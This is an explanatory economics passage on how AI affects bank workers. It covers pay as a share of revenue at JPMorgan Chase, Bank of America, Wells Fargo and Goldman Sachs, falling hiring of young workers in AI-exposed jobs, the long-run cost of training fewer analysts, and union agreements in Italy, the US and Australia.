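Pay as a share of revenue is the closest available substitute for a bank's labour share, which we can't calculate because published accounts don't list everything a bank buys from other firms. These figures come from the banks' annual reports. Pay includes bonuses and benefits, and headcount is for the end of the year. The last column is adjusted for a rise of about 16% in US consumer prices.

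| | Pay as % of revenue, 2021 | 2024 | Pay per employee, 2021 | 2024 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 32% | 29% | $142,000 | $162,000 | −2% |
| Bank of America | 41% | 39% | $174,000 | $188,000 | −6% |
| Wells Fargo | 45% | 43% | $142,000 | $164,000 | About 0 |
| Goldman Sachs | 30% | 31% | $404,000 | $359,000 | −23% |

Pay fell as a share of revenue at three of the four banks, and average pay did not keep up with inflation at three of them. This does not show that AI moved money from staff to shareholders. Higher interest rates raised revenue over these years without requiring banks to pay staff more. JPMorgan Chase's 2024 revenue also included the $7.9 billion Visa gain, without which pay would have been 30% of revenue. Goldman's average pay fell because bonuses were high in 2021, an exceptional year for deals.

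Average pay at Wells Fargo rose by 15% before inflation, while its headcount fell by 13%. If the people who left had earned $60,000 on average, their departure alone would have raised the average by about 9%. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the bank's total pay rose by about 2% even though headcount fell by 7%, because pay per employee rose by 10%.

JPMorgan's latest figures look like the example in which everyone stays and gets a raise. Pay per employee rose by 9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while total pay fell from 31% to 26% of revenue. The one-off gains on Visa and other shares caused most of that fall, and without them pay would have been 29% of revenue.

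Bonuses also make the pay figures harder to interpret. JPMorgan Chase attributes much of its rise in costs to pay linked to revenue. Trading revenue grew by $3.1 billion. If the bank set aside a quarter of that for bonuses, they would account for about $800 million of the $1.4 billion increase in total pay. Without those bonuses, pay per employee would have risen by about 4%, close to the inflation rate, so the average clerk may have had no real raise.

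A trading boom can raise average pay while lowering pay's share of revenue, because traders receive only part of the extra revenue. Both effects can reverse when the boom ends. *JPMorgan's profit rises on investment banking, trading strength* (Saini and Anand, 2026) reports that the bank's trading revenue grew 15% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 35%. Quarterly pay figures are also partly estimates, because banks don't settle bonuses until around the end of the year. Salaries by type of job would be a better guide to whether staff share in the gains from AI, but banks don't publish them.

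### Young people who are not hired

The people who lose most from AI so far may be those who have not started their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month at the same group of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest:

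*0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81*

Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment grew even in the most exposed occupations.

Firms created this gap by hiring fewer young people; young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people use it mostly to help with their own work.

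AI may not be the cause, because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records since 2018. Each row accounts for a different alternative explanation.

| Explanation allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
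| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points (borderline) |
| All three | −8.0 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates seem to explain very little of the gap. They began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, but the gap kept widening after they stabilised and started to fall. The test is imperfect because it measures how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, and the strongest responses were in industries that produce goods.

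Education is a more serious problem. Controlling for it halves the gap, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted students' education or because demand for graduates weakened for other reasons. But AI is also good at the written knowledge that universities teach. If that is why AI harms graduates, controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Pandemic over-hiring can explain only part of the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs. Their employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms, which had hired especially fast, made little difference.

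The pattern is weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the ADP records and only 2 points in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. ADP's clients include too many large firms to represent the whole economy. But the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the two sources disagree mostly in education, health care and public administration. So the disagreement is a weaker reason to doubt the results for office jobs in banks.

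None of these estimates is specific to banking. Bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks have relatively high exposure to AI, while financial managers have relatively low exposure, so a bank could hire fewer tellers and clerks and still need its managers.

Banks seem to be doing this with junior analysts, who prepare models, research and presentations for senior bankers. In April 2024 The New York Times reported that executives at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and other banks were discussing cutting their incoming analyst classes by up to two-thirds. These were only discussions, and AI was much weaker then. Banks rarely publish the size of each class, so it is hard to tell how large the reported slowdown in analyst hiring has been since.

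### What a bank loses by training fewer people

Analysts' routine work is also their training. By building many company valuations, they learn to notice when one looks wrong. Sisodia warns that AI can improve juniors' work faster than it improves their ability to work without it. The bank would then get better reports now, but those juniors would be less prepared to approve reports later in their careers.

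Suppose a bank hires 100 analysts a year for a two-year programme, each costing $200,000 a year, and AI lets it do the same work with 70.

*saving = 30 analysts × 2 years × $200,000 = $12 million per class*

Suppose also that one analyst in ten would have become a senior banker 12 years later. With the smaller class, the bank loses three future senior bankers and saves $4 million today for each. Invested at 8% a year, that $4 million would grow to about $10 million by the time the bank needs them. Before counting the cost of the AI, cutting the class makes financial sense unless replacing each senior banker costs more than $10 million.

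One bank can probably hire replacements from its rivals for less than that. But if every bank makes the same cut, there will be fewer people to hire and their pay will rise. No bank has much reason to prevent this alone, because many of the analysts it trains leave for other firms. Banks would save money now but pay more for experienced staff later, and young people would lose their route into the industry. Those who still got in could earn more because they would be scarce.

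The loss could be smaller if AI also speeds up training. New agents in the American customer-service study caught up quickly when they used an AI assistant, but this shows only how well they worked with the tool. A bank could check whether its analysts are learning by having them do some valuations without AI.

The number of senior bankers needed in 12 years is even harder to predict. If AI can do most of their work by then, training fewer of them now will have done the bank little harm. But the bank would still need people whom regulators and clients could hold responsible for its decisions, and who know enough to disagree with the AI.

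### What unions have negotiated

Strong unions can turn part of a bank's gain into pay or time off. In November 2023, Italian banks and unions agreed a national contract that raised average pay by €435 a month and cut the working week from 37.5 hours to 37. That half-hour is a little less than half the time chatbots saved the average Danish user. The contract followed a jump in bank profits caused by higher interest rates, so workers were sharing in a good year for lending as well as any gains from technology.

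Unions can also change who is harmed by job cuts. In October 2024 Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank, reached a deal with unions as it moved more of its work to new technology. About 7,000 people in Italy would leave by 2027, through voluntary exits and normal turnover, and the bank would hire 3,500 young people. The deal protects current staff from dismissal and keeps some entry-level jobs open, but the bank would still hire only one person for every two who leave.

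Collective bargaining helps American bank workers less because few of them belong to a union. Staff at a Wells Fargo branch in Albuquerque voted to unionize in December 2023, and some other branches followed. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the union saved 45 jobs by disputing the bank's figures on how many calls its AI had removed. Unions can dispute such figures only if they can see how much work remains, so access to a bank's workload figures may be as valuable to them as a promise about jobs.
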